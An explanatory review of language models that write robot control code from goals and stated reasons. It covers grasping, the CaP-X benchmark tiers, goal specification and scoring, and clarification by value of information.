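# Language models that write robot control code from stated goals and reasons

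## Robots, programs and language models: the background

Language models can control robots by writing programs for them. A person says in ordinary words what the robot should achieve, and the model writes code that drives the motors through a set of ready-made functions. Researchers call this approach "code as policy". In robotics, a policy is any rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Engineers have written such programs by hand for decades, but Liang and Zeng (2022) point out in *Robots That Write Their Own Code* that each new task means more programming, which takes time and an expert. A model that writes the program removes much of that work and also takes over decisions that the expert used to make.

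A parent might tell a household robot, "Put the mug on the shelf, because the toddler can reach the table." Before a language model is involved, the robot needs software that can find, reach and hold a mug.

### How a robot arm picks up a mug

A common research arm has seven rotating joints and ends in a two-fingered gripper. Sensors in the joints measure their angles, and a depth camera supplies a colour image and the distance to the surface shown at each pixel. These readings don't identify objects, so to find a mug, a vision model marks the pixels that belong to it. The distances at those pixels give a cloud of points in space.

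Those points are measured from the camera, but the arm needs coordinates measured from a fixed point in the room. The conversion is p_room = R · p_camera + t, where R is a rotation that describes which way the camera faces and t is the camera's position. If the camera hangs 1.2 metres above the table and looks straight down, a point 1.1 metres below the lens is 10 centimetres above the table. If somebody knocks the camera two centimetres sideways and nobody updates t, every later grasp misses by two centimetres.

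The robot next needs a plan for moving its hand. *Robotic Manipulation* (Tedrake, 2020), the notes for an MIT course, builds this plan from poses, each of which combines a position and an orientation. The gripper first moves to a "pregrasp" pose above the object, so that it does not knock the object over on the way in. It then descends to the grasp pose, closes, carries the object to its target pose, opens, and retreats. The plan assumes that the object stays still while the gripper is open and stays fixed in the gripper while the gripper is closed. If a mug slips in the fingers, the second assumption fails, and the plan has no step to detect this.

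The arm itself accepts joint angles, not hand poses. Working out where the hand ends up for a given set of angles is easy, and roboticists call it forward kinematics. A program usually needs the reverse, inverse kinematics: the angles that put the hand at a chosen point. Consider a flat arm with two 40-centimetre segments, a shoulder angle a and an elbow angle b. The hand sits at

x = 40 cos a + 40 cos(a + b), y = 40 sin a + 40 sin(a + b).

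An arm with two 40-centimetre segments can reach a point 40 centimetres from its shoulder by bending its elbow 120 degrees from straight, in either direction, so that the segments and the line to the point form an equilateral triangle. It can't reach a point 90 centimetres away, because its full length is 80 centimetres. For an arm with seven joints moving in three dimensions, there are usually infinitely many sets of joint angles that reach the target, and a solver finds one by repeated approximation. Motion-planning software then looks for a path to those angles on which the arm hits neither the table nor itself.

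The last step is low-level control, in which a controller compares each joint's actual angle with the target angle many times a second and adjusts the motor to shrink the difference. Lecture slides from the University of Washington advise against commands with sudden jumps in acceleration, because controllers follow smooth ones more closely.

Unlike an arm bolted to a table, a legged robot can fall over. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a four-legged robot with 12 joints and a humanoid with 29. It reports that balance requires roughly 83 corrections a second, while the models could issue a command only once every few seconds. Programmers therefore usually leave balance to a gait policy, a neural network that has learned to walk in simulation, and the program tells it how fast to move forward, move sideways and turn. In Project Fetch, Anthropic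 had its Claude models program a robot dog. Those tasks also didn't involve designing the low-level control, and the models still struggled to move a beach ball precisely.

### Five lines of code

With that software in place, the program for picking up the mug is short. The function names below follow those in a test framework that *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced for models that program robots.

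```
position, rotation = sample_grasp_pose("mug")
open_gripper()
goto_pose(position, rotation, z_approach=0.1)
close_gripper()
goto_pose(position + [0, 0, 0.2], rotation)
```

A primitive is a function that the program may call to sense or to move. The interface between the model and the robot consists of the primitives and the observations and error messages that come back.

The first line triggers the most steps. A camera takes a picture, and a segmentation model finds the pixels that match the word "mug". Grounding, the connection between a word and the thing it stands for, therefore depends here on a separate vision model as well as the language model. A grasp planner, Contact-GraspNet in the case of CaP-X, then proposes many ways to grip the mug and gives each a confidence score. The scores don't account for the wider task. Fu and colleagues show model-written code that rejected high-scoring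 sideways grasps because a grasp from above is more reliable on a tabletop. The scores also don't reflect whether the mug is full of hot tea.

The third line moves the gripper down to the grasp position from ten centimetres above it. A solver handles the inverse kinematics, and the joint controllers drive the motors. The framework runs the solver up to 15 times, stopping early once successive answers barely differ. In the simulator, `close_gripper` sets the fingers to closed, runs the physics for 30 steps and returns nothing. The program therefore can't detect a missed grasp, and the last line raises the gripper twenty centimetres even if it is empty.

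The program is easy to write, but it is hard to build the functions it calls and to decide which calls this kitchen and this request need.

### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. To generate text, software repeatedly picks a likely token and adds it to the text. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that first showed how capable such models could be, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026). Further training turned language models into assistants that follow instructions, and later into coding agents, which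 write code, run it, read the result and revise the code.

Language models are trained on millions of lines of code as well as ordinary prose. They learn the syntax of languages like Python from the code, and a good deal about objects such as mugs and shelves from the prose. Function names such as `close_gripper` help the model connect the two because they are close to English. The model cannot learn a particular robot's list of functions from training, so the prompt supplies it. Liang and Zeng gave their model the names of the available functions and a few instructions paired with finished code. Fu and colleagues tested models with and without such examples. Without them, the models saw only each function's name, its inputs and outputs, and a short description. Almost all the models did better with examples, but the stronger ones could write working programs without them.

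Code that looks correct may still fail. When Fu and colleagues asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to stack a red cube on a green one, it wrote tidy code that found both cubes, moved the hand above the green cube and opened the gripper, but never picked up the red cube. On a real arm, the model succeeded in 3 of 25 attempts. After further training in simulation, with a reward for programs that worked, it succeeded in 19 of 25, while code written by human experts succeeded in 21.

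### Code as policy, direct control and vision-language-action models

A model can also control a robot without writing a program. Under direct control, it receives a camera image, outputs one movement, then repeats the process with a new image. A vision-language-action model (VLA) works the same way, but its makers have trained it specially for the task on recordings of robots at work. Google's RT-2, the first VLA, came out in July 2023. For each new image, it produced a short string of numbers for the gripper's position, three rotation angles and how far to open the fingers. According to Lee, Google needed 13 robots, 17 months and more than 130,000 human-guided demonstrations to train it.

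In practice, code as policy differs from a VLA in when the model has to run. Once written, a program runs at the computer's speed, even if the model is slow or absent. In tests by Berman and colleagues, several models wrote Python controllers that kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. Some of them did far worse when they had to set the motors directly, even though the simulator paused while they generated their output. A person can also read a program before it runs. A VLA has no comparable program to read, but it does better at tasks like folding a shirt, where contact with the object keeps changing and nobody knows how to write down the rules.

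Until recently direct control looked like the weakest of the three. In July 2026 Berman and colleagues reported that the best model completed 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks when it controlled a robot arm one movement at a time. According to Isola's *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), researchers doubted that language models could take full control because they thought the models were too slow and had a poor sense of space and of physical cause and effect. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that it briefly led a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialist VLAs, by specifying gripper positions directly. By late November general language models held the top two places in a wider index, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

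*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared ways of controlling a two-armed robot. On a hard object-selection test, Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts when it steered from camera images, while a classical control stack succeeded in 30%. When Astra instead chose from ready-made movements based on text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts, even though the test was easier. This is one company's trial on one robot, but it suggests that the software a program calls can limit a strong model. However, a finished program avoids two problems with Astra's steering, which cost about five dollars an attempt and, as Williams describes, paused for several seconds between movements.

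Some work also mixes these categories. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a benchmark in late November in which each model practises a task five times with a simulated humanoid, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes.

### From parsed commands to written programs

People gave robots orders in English long before language models wrote robot control code. The older systems parsed a sentence into a formal structure, such as a logical formula, and engineers built detectors and controllers to connect each symbol to something the robot could see or do. Cohen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding*, see advantages in formal structures, which are precise and allow proofs of safety. But the robot can represent only the meanings that someone has provided for. Examples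 of sentences paired with formulas were also scarce, so translation systems had little to learn from. Fu and colleagues, citing 2011 work by Stefanie Tellex and others, describe planners from that period as limited to calling functions.

In 2022 language models took over the planning. Google's SayCan, released that April, had a library of trained skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". For each skill, the system multiplied the probability that the language model gave to the description as the next step by an estimate of how likely the skill was to succeed from where the robot stood. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product, which kept it from choosing a sensible step that was impossible at that moment.

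SayCan assumed that every step had worked. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) instead gave the model written reports on the scene during the task. In a simulation with deliberate disturbances, the system put blocks into bowls of the same colour in 56% of trials when the reports only listed the objects present, and in 82% when they also listed which parts of the task were finished. Stacking all the blocks remained difficult, with a success rate of 26%.

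These planners could choose only from the skills in the library. An instruction such as "Move the mug a hand's width further from the edge" requires a measurement and some arithmetic, and the fixed skills provided neither. Later in 2022, Liang, Zeng and others at Google presented Code as Policies, in which the model wrote the program itself, with calculations, conditions and loops.

### The goal and the reason

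The parent's sentence has two parts. One is the goal, the state of the world that the person asks for, in this case that the mug is on the shelf. Cohen and colleagues separate descriptions of a goal from descriptions of actions, with "avoid the red room" as their example. A formula for "not in the red room" applies in any building, whereas a list of moves (north, north, west) fits one floor plan. The five-line program above is a list of actions. Even with a few more lines to carry the mug to the shelf, it would specify only how to move, not what should be true at the end.

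The reason, or stated motivation, is why the person wants the goal. Here, the reason is that the toddler can reach the table. The reason affects what counts as a good program. If the bottom shelf is 40 centimetres off the floor, putting the mug there satisfies the goal, but the toddler can still reach it. If the shelf is full, putting the mug in a high cupboard would keep it out of reach, although the parent didn't ask for that. The reason also applies to a pair of scissors next to the mug, even though the goal doesn't mention them. The parent may want the scissors moved as well, or may be annoyed to find the whole table cleared.

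That sentence raises three questions. One is how a model turns a goal and a reason in English into calls to particular functions with particular numbers, and what happens when the first attempt fails. Another is how to judge success, since a check that the mug is on the shelf would pass a mug on the bottom shelf. The last is whether a working program shows any understanding of what the parent wanted. Public code and tutorials are full of pick-and-place routines, so a model might produce the right five lines by imitating patterns in its training text, without tracking what the goal requires in this kitchen. The mug program alone cannot show whether this happened, because a model that understood the request could write the same lines.

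## Turning a goal and its reason into something checkable

Before a model writes a program for the mug, someone has to decide what counts as success, often by turning the request into a list of conditions that must hold when the robot stops. A person can compare the list with what they asked for, and software can later check whether the room meets the conditions. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a thesis on robots whose behaviour people can verify, examines the robot's interpretation of a request separately from its plan. If the mug ends up in the sink, people can then tell whether the model misread the request or understood it but wrote a bad program.

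### Conditions on the final state

Planning software describes a room as a set of facts, such as on(mug, table). A fact in the set is true, and a fact outside it is false. A goal G is also a set of facts, and a state s satisfies the goal if it contains all of them:

G ⊆ s.

Anything not specified in G can end up in any state. If G contains only on(mug, shelf), the robot succeeds even if the mug is on its side and has spilled tea on the shelf.

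The usual notation for such problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the possible facts and actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. An action a therefore changes a state s into

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), provided that pre(a) ⊆ s.

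In PDDL, the action of putting something down and the parent's goal might look like this:

```
(:action put-on
  :parameters (?item ?surface)
  :precondition (holding ?item)
  :effect (and (on ?item ?surface) (hand-empty)
               (not (holding ?item))))

(:goal (and (on mug shelf) (upright mug) (hand-empty)))
```

With the goal in this form, a planner can search for a sequence of actions that reaches it, so the language model doesn't have to write the plan. In code as policy, the model writes the program, but the same conditions can be used afterwards to test whether the goal was reached, as long as the robot can measure them.

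Some requests can't be checked from the final state alone. After a robot pets a cat, for example, the cat may be exactly where it was before. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets a goal contain required actions, in order, followed by conditions on the final state. Other requests have many acceptable final states. A robot that has to put two apples into two jars, one in each, can put either apple in either jar. In BEHAVIOR, one of the two household simulators the paper uses, a task has more than 4,000 acceptable sets of conditions on average, and a fair score has to accept any of them.

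### From a sentence to a list

To translate a sentence into conditions, a language model needs a list of the objects and conditions it may use. In *Integrating Intent Understanding and Optimal Behavior Planning for Behavior Tree Generation*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) put this list in the prompt for a robot waiter in a simulated café, along with a few worked examples. The list had 80 objects and eight kinds of condition, including On, Dirty and RobotNear. For "Please come to the bar", the correct output was RobotNear(Bar).

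Software then checked the model's formula for broken syntax and for objects or conditions that didn't exist in the café. It returned any errors to the model, which could try again up to five times. Finally, a planner turned the goal into a behaviour tree, a branching structure of checks and actions that controls the robot. The planner provably reaches any attainable goal at the lowest cost, even if the model has specified the wrong drink.

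Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 100 instructions, each with an expected goal. These are the results with five worked examples in the prompt:

| Instructions | Correct grammar | Correct interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 easy (one condition) | 100% | 90.7% |
| 30 medium (two conditions) | 99.3% | 82.0% |
| 40 hard (three conditions, with "and", "or" and "not") | 96.0% | 65.0% |

On the hard instructions, about three in ten of the model's goals were valid formulas with the wrong meaning. The automatic check missed these errors because it tested only whether a formula was valid. Worked examples helped a lot; without any, the model interpreted only 42% of the hard instructions correctly. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a syntax checker still won't catch the ones that remain.

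*HEIR* (2026), a more recent system that runs on real robots, keeps the translation step but uses a looser format. A language model interprets a request such as "Bring me that folder" once, before the robot moves. The model describes the task in terms of the actual scene, names the objects to handle and the goal entities, and sketches a plan. A separate planner then decides each step based on the robot's current state, using the sketch as background.

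### Scoring the list

Chen and colleagues counted a goal as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the expected one. A finer score gives partial credit. Suppose the correct list for the mug has three conditions:

on(mug, shelf), upright(mug), hand_empty.

A model proposes four:

on(mug, shelf), hand_empty, near(robot, shelf), clear(table).

Two of the four are correct. Precision is the share of the proposed conditions that are correct, here 2/4 = 0.50. Recall is the share of the correct conditions that the model found, here 2/3 = 0.67. The F1 score combines them. If TP is the number of correct proposals, FP the number of wrong ones and FN the number of conditions the model missed, then

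F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 4 / (4 + 2 + 1) = 0.57.

F1 gives every mistake the same weight, but on a robot some mistakes do much more harm than others. The condition near(robot, shelf) is harmless because the robot will be standing there anyway. Without upright(mug), the robot could spill the tea, and clear(table) would make it remove the newspaper, keys and lunch from the table.

Li and colleagues scored 18 models this way in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F1 in the BEHAVIOR simulator, 0.827, but the best in the other simulator, VirtualHome, was only 0.427, by o1-preview. The models mostly proposed too many conditions. In VirtualHome, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 70% of the correct conditions, but only 22% of its proposals were correct. Models often included intermediate steps in the goal. GPT-4o, for example, included an open freezer in the goal of having a drink. For "serve a meal",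 every model put the chicken on the table when it should have been on a plate. Li and colleagues think the models copied this from how people talk, since people do say "put the chicken on the table".

Some of these errors may be due more to the test than to the models. *Generate-then-Rank* (Lei and Liang, 2026) describes a dishwashing task where the correct answer requires the dishwasher to be closed and switched on, and the plate, the cup and the dish soap all to be "on" it. A sensible person might forget the soap or write that the plate is inside the machine, and would lose points for either.

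Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 0.258 on 68 VirtualHome items. After Lei and Liang trained it on 274 items from other kinds of chore, it scored 0.716 on the same 68. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a much larger model without this training, scored 0.434 on the full set of 342 items. The training probably taught Qwen which conditions the people who wrote the answers tend to include, since a few hundred examples can't have taught it much about household chores.

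A second round of training taught the model to rank several of its own candidate goals, but this raised the score only to 0.736. The model still scored lower on relations between objects, such as the mug being on the shelf (0.642), than on the states of single objects (0.887). An analysis of an earlier version found that in 19 of the 68 cases, the model had generated a better set of relations than the one it selected.

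### What the reason adds

Whoever writes the correct answers for such a test also decides whether the reason counts. A list based only on the words "put the mug on the shelf" has no place for the toddler. Suppose the toddler can reach 90 centimetres above the floor, and the kitchen offers three places for the mug:

| Place | On a shelf? | Out of the toddler's reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom shelf, 40 cm | Yes | No |
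| Top shelf, 150 cm | Yes | Yes |
| High counter, 110 cm | No | Yes |

The reason can settle an ambiguity in the goal. "The shelf" could mean either shelf, but only the top one fits the remark about the toddler.

It can also add a constraint. If the parent had said "any shelf", there would be no ambiguity to settle, and only the reason would rule out the bottom one, which a planner that looks for the shortest route might well choose. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, use a formal definition that fits this case. A stated goal G_said is misaligned with the true goal G_true if some sequence of actions reaches a final state s with

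G_said ⊆ s but G_true ⊄ s.

Here G_said contains on(mug, shelf), and G_true also contains out_of_reach(mug, toddler). A trip to the bottom shelf reaches one and not the other.

A robot has no sensor for "out of reach", so the model has to replace the new condition with something measurable, such as a height above one metre. The model takes that number from its general knowledge about toddlers, and the number will be wrong if there is a chair next to the shelf. The condition also has to hold for longer than the original goal, because a robot might put the mug on the floor for a minute while it makes room on the top shelf. A check of the final state would miss this, so the goal needs a condition that holds at all times. Temporal logic, a notation for how facts change over time, can express such a condition, but Li and colleagues left that part of the notation out of their framework.

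Lastly, a reason can permit a substitute. If the top shelf is full, a planner that knows only on(mug, top_shelf) may find no plan at all, whereas one that also has the reason can use the high counter. The permission should apply only when the shelf really is full:

on(mug, top_shelf) ∨ (full(top_shelf) ∧ on(mug, counter)).

A plain "or" would allow the second choice even when the first is available. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a customer asks for yogurt and says that coffee is fine if there is none. If the model writes this as "yogurt or coffee", the planner will try whichever takes less effort, and the customer may get coffee even though there is yogurt in the fridge.

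The parent may also have had another reason for wanting the shelf in particular. *Distill* (2026) handles this by having users indicate, for each action in a task, whether they care about the action itself or only its result. If a hospital robot's task is to deliver ibuprofen to a doctor, and the user cares only that the doctor has it, the robot can ask a nurse to deliver it instead.

A stated reason can also be mistaken. For example, the toddler may be at a grandparent's house. If the reason reveals that the person means harm, the robot shouldn't pursue the goal at all.

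### Requests that leave something out

People often name an outcome and leave the action to the listener. Wake, Kanehira and colleagues (2023) tested this with 14 household scenarios in VirtualHome in *ChatGPT Empowered Long-Step Robot Control in Various Environments*. They gave GPT-3.5 instructions that named the action, such as "Turn on the TV", and in a follow-up experiment used versions that named the outcome, such as "Let's watch TV". The model planned each scenario five times with each wording, and its plans succeeded in 25 of 70 runs with the action wording and 28 of 70 with the outcome wording.

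The totals are similar, but some individual results differ. "Place the condiment bottle on the table" worked in all five runs, while a more detailed instruction to fetch it from the bookshelf failed every time. "Find another place for the knife" worked in three runs, while an instruction to move the knife to another place on the table worked in all five.

This is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because the model was given only the objects that each scenario needed. With a television on the list, "Let's watch TV" was hard to misinterpret. Some of the outcome versions, such as "Warm the pie using the stove", still name the action. The failures that Wake and colleagues examined had more to do with using the simulator's commands, such as confusing Put with PutIn or omitting the step of opening a container first.

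Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested whether models meet requirements that users don't mention. Their 205 scenarios involve a phone assistant, not a robot. For example, a user might ask it to delete old documents to free up space and assume it will keep files that have no backup. The assistant can find out which files these are by looking, but it isn't allowed to ask. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. In the scenarios it failed, it met nearly half of the requirements on average. Extra reasoning time helped only two of the models, which improved by about 1.5 percentage points.

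Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed, so the 48.3% isn't a success rate for everyday requests. All 16 models are also older than GPT-6 Astra. Still, the models often acted on what they already knew without looking for more information, and that mistake would matter just as much on a robot. For example, a robot might put the mug on the nearest shelf without checking its height.

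Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 planning problems, each with a goal of two to six conditions, in five standard domains such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. They deleted at least one condition from the robot's copy of the goal. They also added false facts to the human's version of the starting state, so that the human expected a plan that wouldn't work in reality. Each model received the incomplete goal, both versions of the starting state and the human's plan, and had to work out the full goal.

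Qwen3.5-27B did best overall, finding 44% of the hidden conditions in the block-stacking problems and 75% in the rover problems. Its complete answer was exactly right in only 19% and 52% of these problems, respectively. One cause was unwanted conditions. Qwen added at least one to 25% of its block-stacking answers, and Mistral-Small-24B did so in 82% of its answers, with an average of four each. A wrongly added condition may be worse than a missing one, because the robot will move something that should have stayed where it was.

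The hidden conditions in these problems have no purpose behind them, so common sense about toddlers and hot tea would not help. The models had to infer the goal from a plan, which is a narrower skill than understanding what somebody wants. These mid-sized open models were unreliable at it.

### Using a reason that the person has stated

In all of these experiments, the model had to infer something the person left unsaid. Using a stated reason, such as the one the parent gave for moving the mug, ought to be easier because the model only has to connect it to the room.

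In one of Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios, a user asks the phone to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Connecting the AirPods does what the user asked, but sharing them also requires mono sound, because in stereo each earbud carries only one channel. The left-right balance is far off-centre and must also be reset to the middle. In a run that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter reproduce, the model made both changes, explained that they were for sharing the earbuds, and restarted the podcast.

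Still, we can't tell from this run whether the reason made the difference, because there is no matching run without it. The model might switch to mono whenever it connects someone else's earbuds. A better experiment would keep the request and the scene the same and change only the reason, for example from "because the toddler can reach the table" to "because I need to wipe the table", which would make the bottom shelf acceptable. None of the studies above makes this comparison, and published experiments that do are hard to find, if any exist. The evidence that models miss unstated aims is much stronger than the evidence on whether a stated reason changes the programs they write.

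### When to ask and when to infer

A model that can't tell which shelf the parent means can guess or ask. A wrong guess may waste a minute, or it may leave a hot mug where a toddler can grab it. Asking takes up the parent's attention, and a robot that asks about everything doesn't save the parent any work.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) puts these costs on a single scale. Its method, REVOIR, keeps a short list of weighted hypotheses, written in plain language, about what the user wants. A language model proposes the hypotheses and scores how well each one fits the conversation. This approximates Bayes' rule, under which a hypothesis gains weight if a user with that goal would be likely to say what this user said.

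Suppose the model gives the top shelf a weight of 0.7 and the bottom shelf 0.3, and that a correct placement is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Choosing the top shelf without asking has an expected value of 0.70. Asking the parent would identify the correct shelf, so if the burden on the parent counts as 0.05, asking is worth 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, and the robot should ask.

Now the parent mentions the toddler. Say that half of the parents who want the top shelf would give this reason, but only 2% of those who want the bottom shelf. The weight on the top shelf becomes

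(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.02) = 0.98.

Acting is now worth 0.98 and asking is still worth 0.95, so the robot should go ahead. The reason has made the question unnecessary.

The chance of a later correction also favours acting. Suppose the robot isn't given the reason, but a parent will correct a wrong placement, with a penalty of 0.10 for the correction. Acting then has an expected value of 0.70 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.97, slightly more than asking. This assumes that the mistake does no damage before the parent corrects it. If the mug is full of hot tea, a wrong placement should count as a large loss, and the robot should ask.

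A real system doesn't have these numbers, so REVOIR estimates them by simulation. For each possible question, a language model generates the answers a user might give under the different hypotheses. REVOIR updates the weights after each answer and estimates how good the robot's best action would then be. It asks a question only if the expected result, minus a penalty for the question and the answer, is better than the expected result of acting now.

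Another approach is to keep asking questions until the uncertainty is low enough, but not all uncertainty matters. The robot may be very uncertain about which way the mug's handle should point, and the parent probably doesn't care. In a test with ambiguous factual questions and GPT-5.4-mini, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that two methods that try to reduce uncertainty gave answers similar in quality to REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

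REVOIR was also tested on cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen, where each user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. With examples from other users in the prompt, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than a policy of always asking. However, a language model simulated the users, and REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking. A household robot may need to ask about problems it discovers only during the task, such as a full shelf.

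Models seldom ask clarifying questions without a method like this. None of the models in Sikes and Sreedharan's first experiment asked a question unprompted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models asked for very little clarification at higher effort settings, apparently because they put the extra effort into writing a better answer.

Simply telling a model to ask questions has mixed results. Sikes and Sreedharan tried this with another language model answering as the human. Gemma-4-26B's share of exactly correct goals in the block-stacking problems rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen's share in the rover problems fell from 52% to 37%. Qwen also added unwanted conditions to 36% of its answers on average, up from 11%. The simulated human sometimes gave false information, which may partly explain the worse results, though real people also give confused answers.

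The robot can often use its sensors to answer a question before asking the parent. A depth camera can measure the height of both shelves and show whether either has room for a mug, without any effort from the parent, but only if the program has a function it can call to take that measurement.

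## Choosing what the program may call

The people who connect the model to the robot decide how easily the model's program can measure a shelf. They might supply a function that returns the height of a named shelf, or only a depth image from which the program has to calculate the height. These options differ in abstraction level, meaning how much of the task one primitive does.

### From motor torques to learned policies

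| What the program sets | What the model must work out | What the program can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Motor torques (the turning force at each joint) | Every correction that keeps the arm or body steady | Nothing, within the limits of the motors |
| Joint angles | Which angles bring the hand to the mug | How stiffly the arm holds its position |
| Hand positions | Where the mug is and how to grip it | The path of the elbow, and usually the force of contact |
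| Ready-made skills, such as "pick up the mug" | Which steps to take, and in what order | How each skill does its job |
| A learned policy that takes an instruction | When to use the policy and whether it worked | Movements the policy hasn't learned |

Further down the table, the model has less to work out, but the program has less control. Sometimes a single missing argument causes this loss. In the CaP-X simulator, `close_gripper` takes no arguments and always closes the fingers fully, so a program can't set a lighter grip for a paper cup. `goto_pose` sets where the hand ends up but not how it gets there, so a program has to split the movement into short steps to keep a full mug level on the way.

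*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that program robots, describes GenCHiP, a system that let model-written programs choose how far the arm yields when it touches something. Together with estimates of the objects' positions, this more than tripled performance on one set of precise assembly tasks and quadrupled it on another. If a peg is slightly off-centre, a program that can set only positions will keep pushing it against the rim of the hole, whereas a yielding arm can let it slide in.

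Some interfaces don't fit the table. In Language to Rewards, another system from the survey, the model set the terms of a scoring rule instead of commanding movements, and an optimiser searched for movements that scored well. The system solved 90% of the test tasks, compared with 50% for a version that used the primitives from Code as Policies.

### The four single-turn tiers of CaP-X

Fu and colleagues built CaP-X partly to find out how much of a robot program's success comes from the model and how much from the functions people wrote for it. They gave 12 language models the same seven tasks with different sets of functions. Five tasks used one arm, which had to lift a cube, stack two cubes, re-stack cubes, wipe up a spill or insert a peg. The other two used two arms, which had to lift an object together or pass one from hand to hand. Each model had 100 trials per task in each condition,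 or "tier". In tiers S1 to S4, the model writes one program and can't revise it, while four other tiers allow revision.

In S1, the model can call high-level functions designed by people, such as `sample_grasp_pose`. It also has privileged state, meaning that the simulator supplies the exact position and outline of every object, so programs in S1 don't fail because of perception errors.

S2 has the same functions, but they depend on real vision models that work from colour and depth images. The difference in performance between S1 and S2 therefore measures the effect of imperfect perception.

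S3 replaces the high-level functions with their components, such as a segmentation model, a grasp planner and an inverse kinematics solver. The documentation includes usage examples. S4 offers the same components without the examples.

In S1 and S2, a program can find a way to grip the mug with one call:

```
position, rotation = sample_grasp_pose("mug")
```

In S3 and S4, it needs something like this, adapted from the documentation of the low-level functions:

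```
cam = get_observation()["robot0_robotview"]
rgb = cam["images"]["rgb"]
depth = cam["images"]["depth"][:, :, 0]

masks = segment_sam3_text_prompt(rgb, "mug")
mask = max(masks, key=lambda m: m["score"])["mask"]

grasps, scores = plan_grasp(depth, cam["intrinsics"],
                            mask.astype(np.int32))
best = cam["pose_mat"] @ grasps[scores.argmax()]

position = best[:3, 3]
rotation = matrix_to_quaternion(best[:3, :3])
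```

The longer version spells out the steps that `sample_grasp_pose` hides. The grasp planner returns its suggestions in the camera's coordinates, so the line with `pose_mat` converts the best one to the room's. If the model omits that line, the arm reaches for a point that may be far from the mug. The last line calls a function that converts a rotation into a quaternion, four numbers that describe an orientation. The interface doesn't supply this function, so the model has to write it too. The solver takes the number called w first, but SciPy, a popular Python library, puts it last by default, and a program that mixes up the two orders will twist the hand the wrong way.

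Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4. Crashes explain only part of the fall, so the models also wrote more programs that ran but failed. The drop from S2 to S3 probably understates how much the high-level functions helped, because S3 also adds the usage examples that helped almost all the models. The low-level programs also took longer to write. For cube stacking, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 6.8 seconds in S1, 9.6 in S2 and 23.8 in S3.

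The low-level functions allow programs that the high-level ones don't. For the spill task, one model wrote code that asked a vision model to point at the "brown spill" and then segmented the area around that point. If this failed, the program searched for a "stain" and then for "brown liquid". A program can't search this way if it can only make a single call that finds the spill or returns nothing.

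At either level, the program depends on the accuracy of the functions it calls, which *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes as a ceiling on what rearranging them can achieve. When Fu and colleagues asked their segmentation model for a can of alphabet soup, it often marked the tomato sauce. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If a program makes n calls, each of which works with probability p, and it never checks or retries, its chance of success is

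pⁿ, for example 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

assuming that the failures are independent.

### The human reference

Fu and colleagues compared the models with programs written by people, which succeeded in 88.5% of single-turn trials on average. No model matched this rate with a single program in S4.

Seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of experience programming robots, wrote these programs. They used the same functions as the models and wrote one script for each task and tier. Unlike the models, they could run a script, read the record of the run, fix the script and try again until it worked reliably. A cube task took them less than a day. Peg insertion and the two-armed handover took two to three weeks each, including time spent comparing functions and keeping up with changes to the software.

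The human average of 88.5% is close to the best that an expert can do with a fixed program after a lot of testing, and Fu and colleagues describe it that way. For a model that gets only one attempt, the natural comparison would be an expert's first attempt. The average also leaves out re-stacking, where the human programs succeeded in only 47% of trials. With re-stacking included, it falls to 82.6%. Fu and colleagues dropped that task from the single-turn tests because the models, which had no picture of the scene, didn't write code to check how the cubes were arranged before moving them.

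### Stronger models need fewer ready-made functions

The models in CaP-X date from 2025 or earlier. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, October 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 far less help on the same seven tasks. The model worked in a terminal connected to ROS 2, the standard software for accessing research robots' sensors and controllers. It had the documentation and a few starter tools, such as one for saving a camera image, but no grasp planner or access to the simulator's exact state. It succeeded in 99.0% of trials overall and 100% on peg insertion. Three earlier agents had scored 0%, 1% and 9% on peg insertion with functions that people had designed for them.

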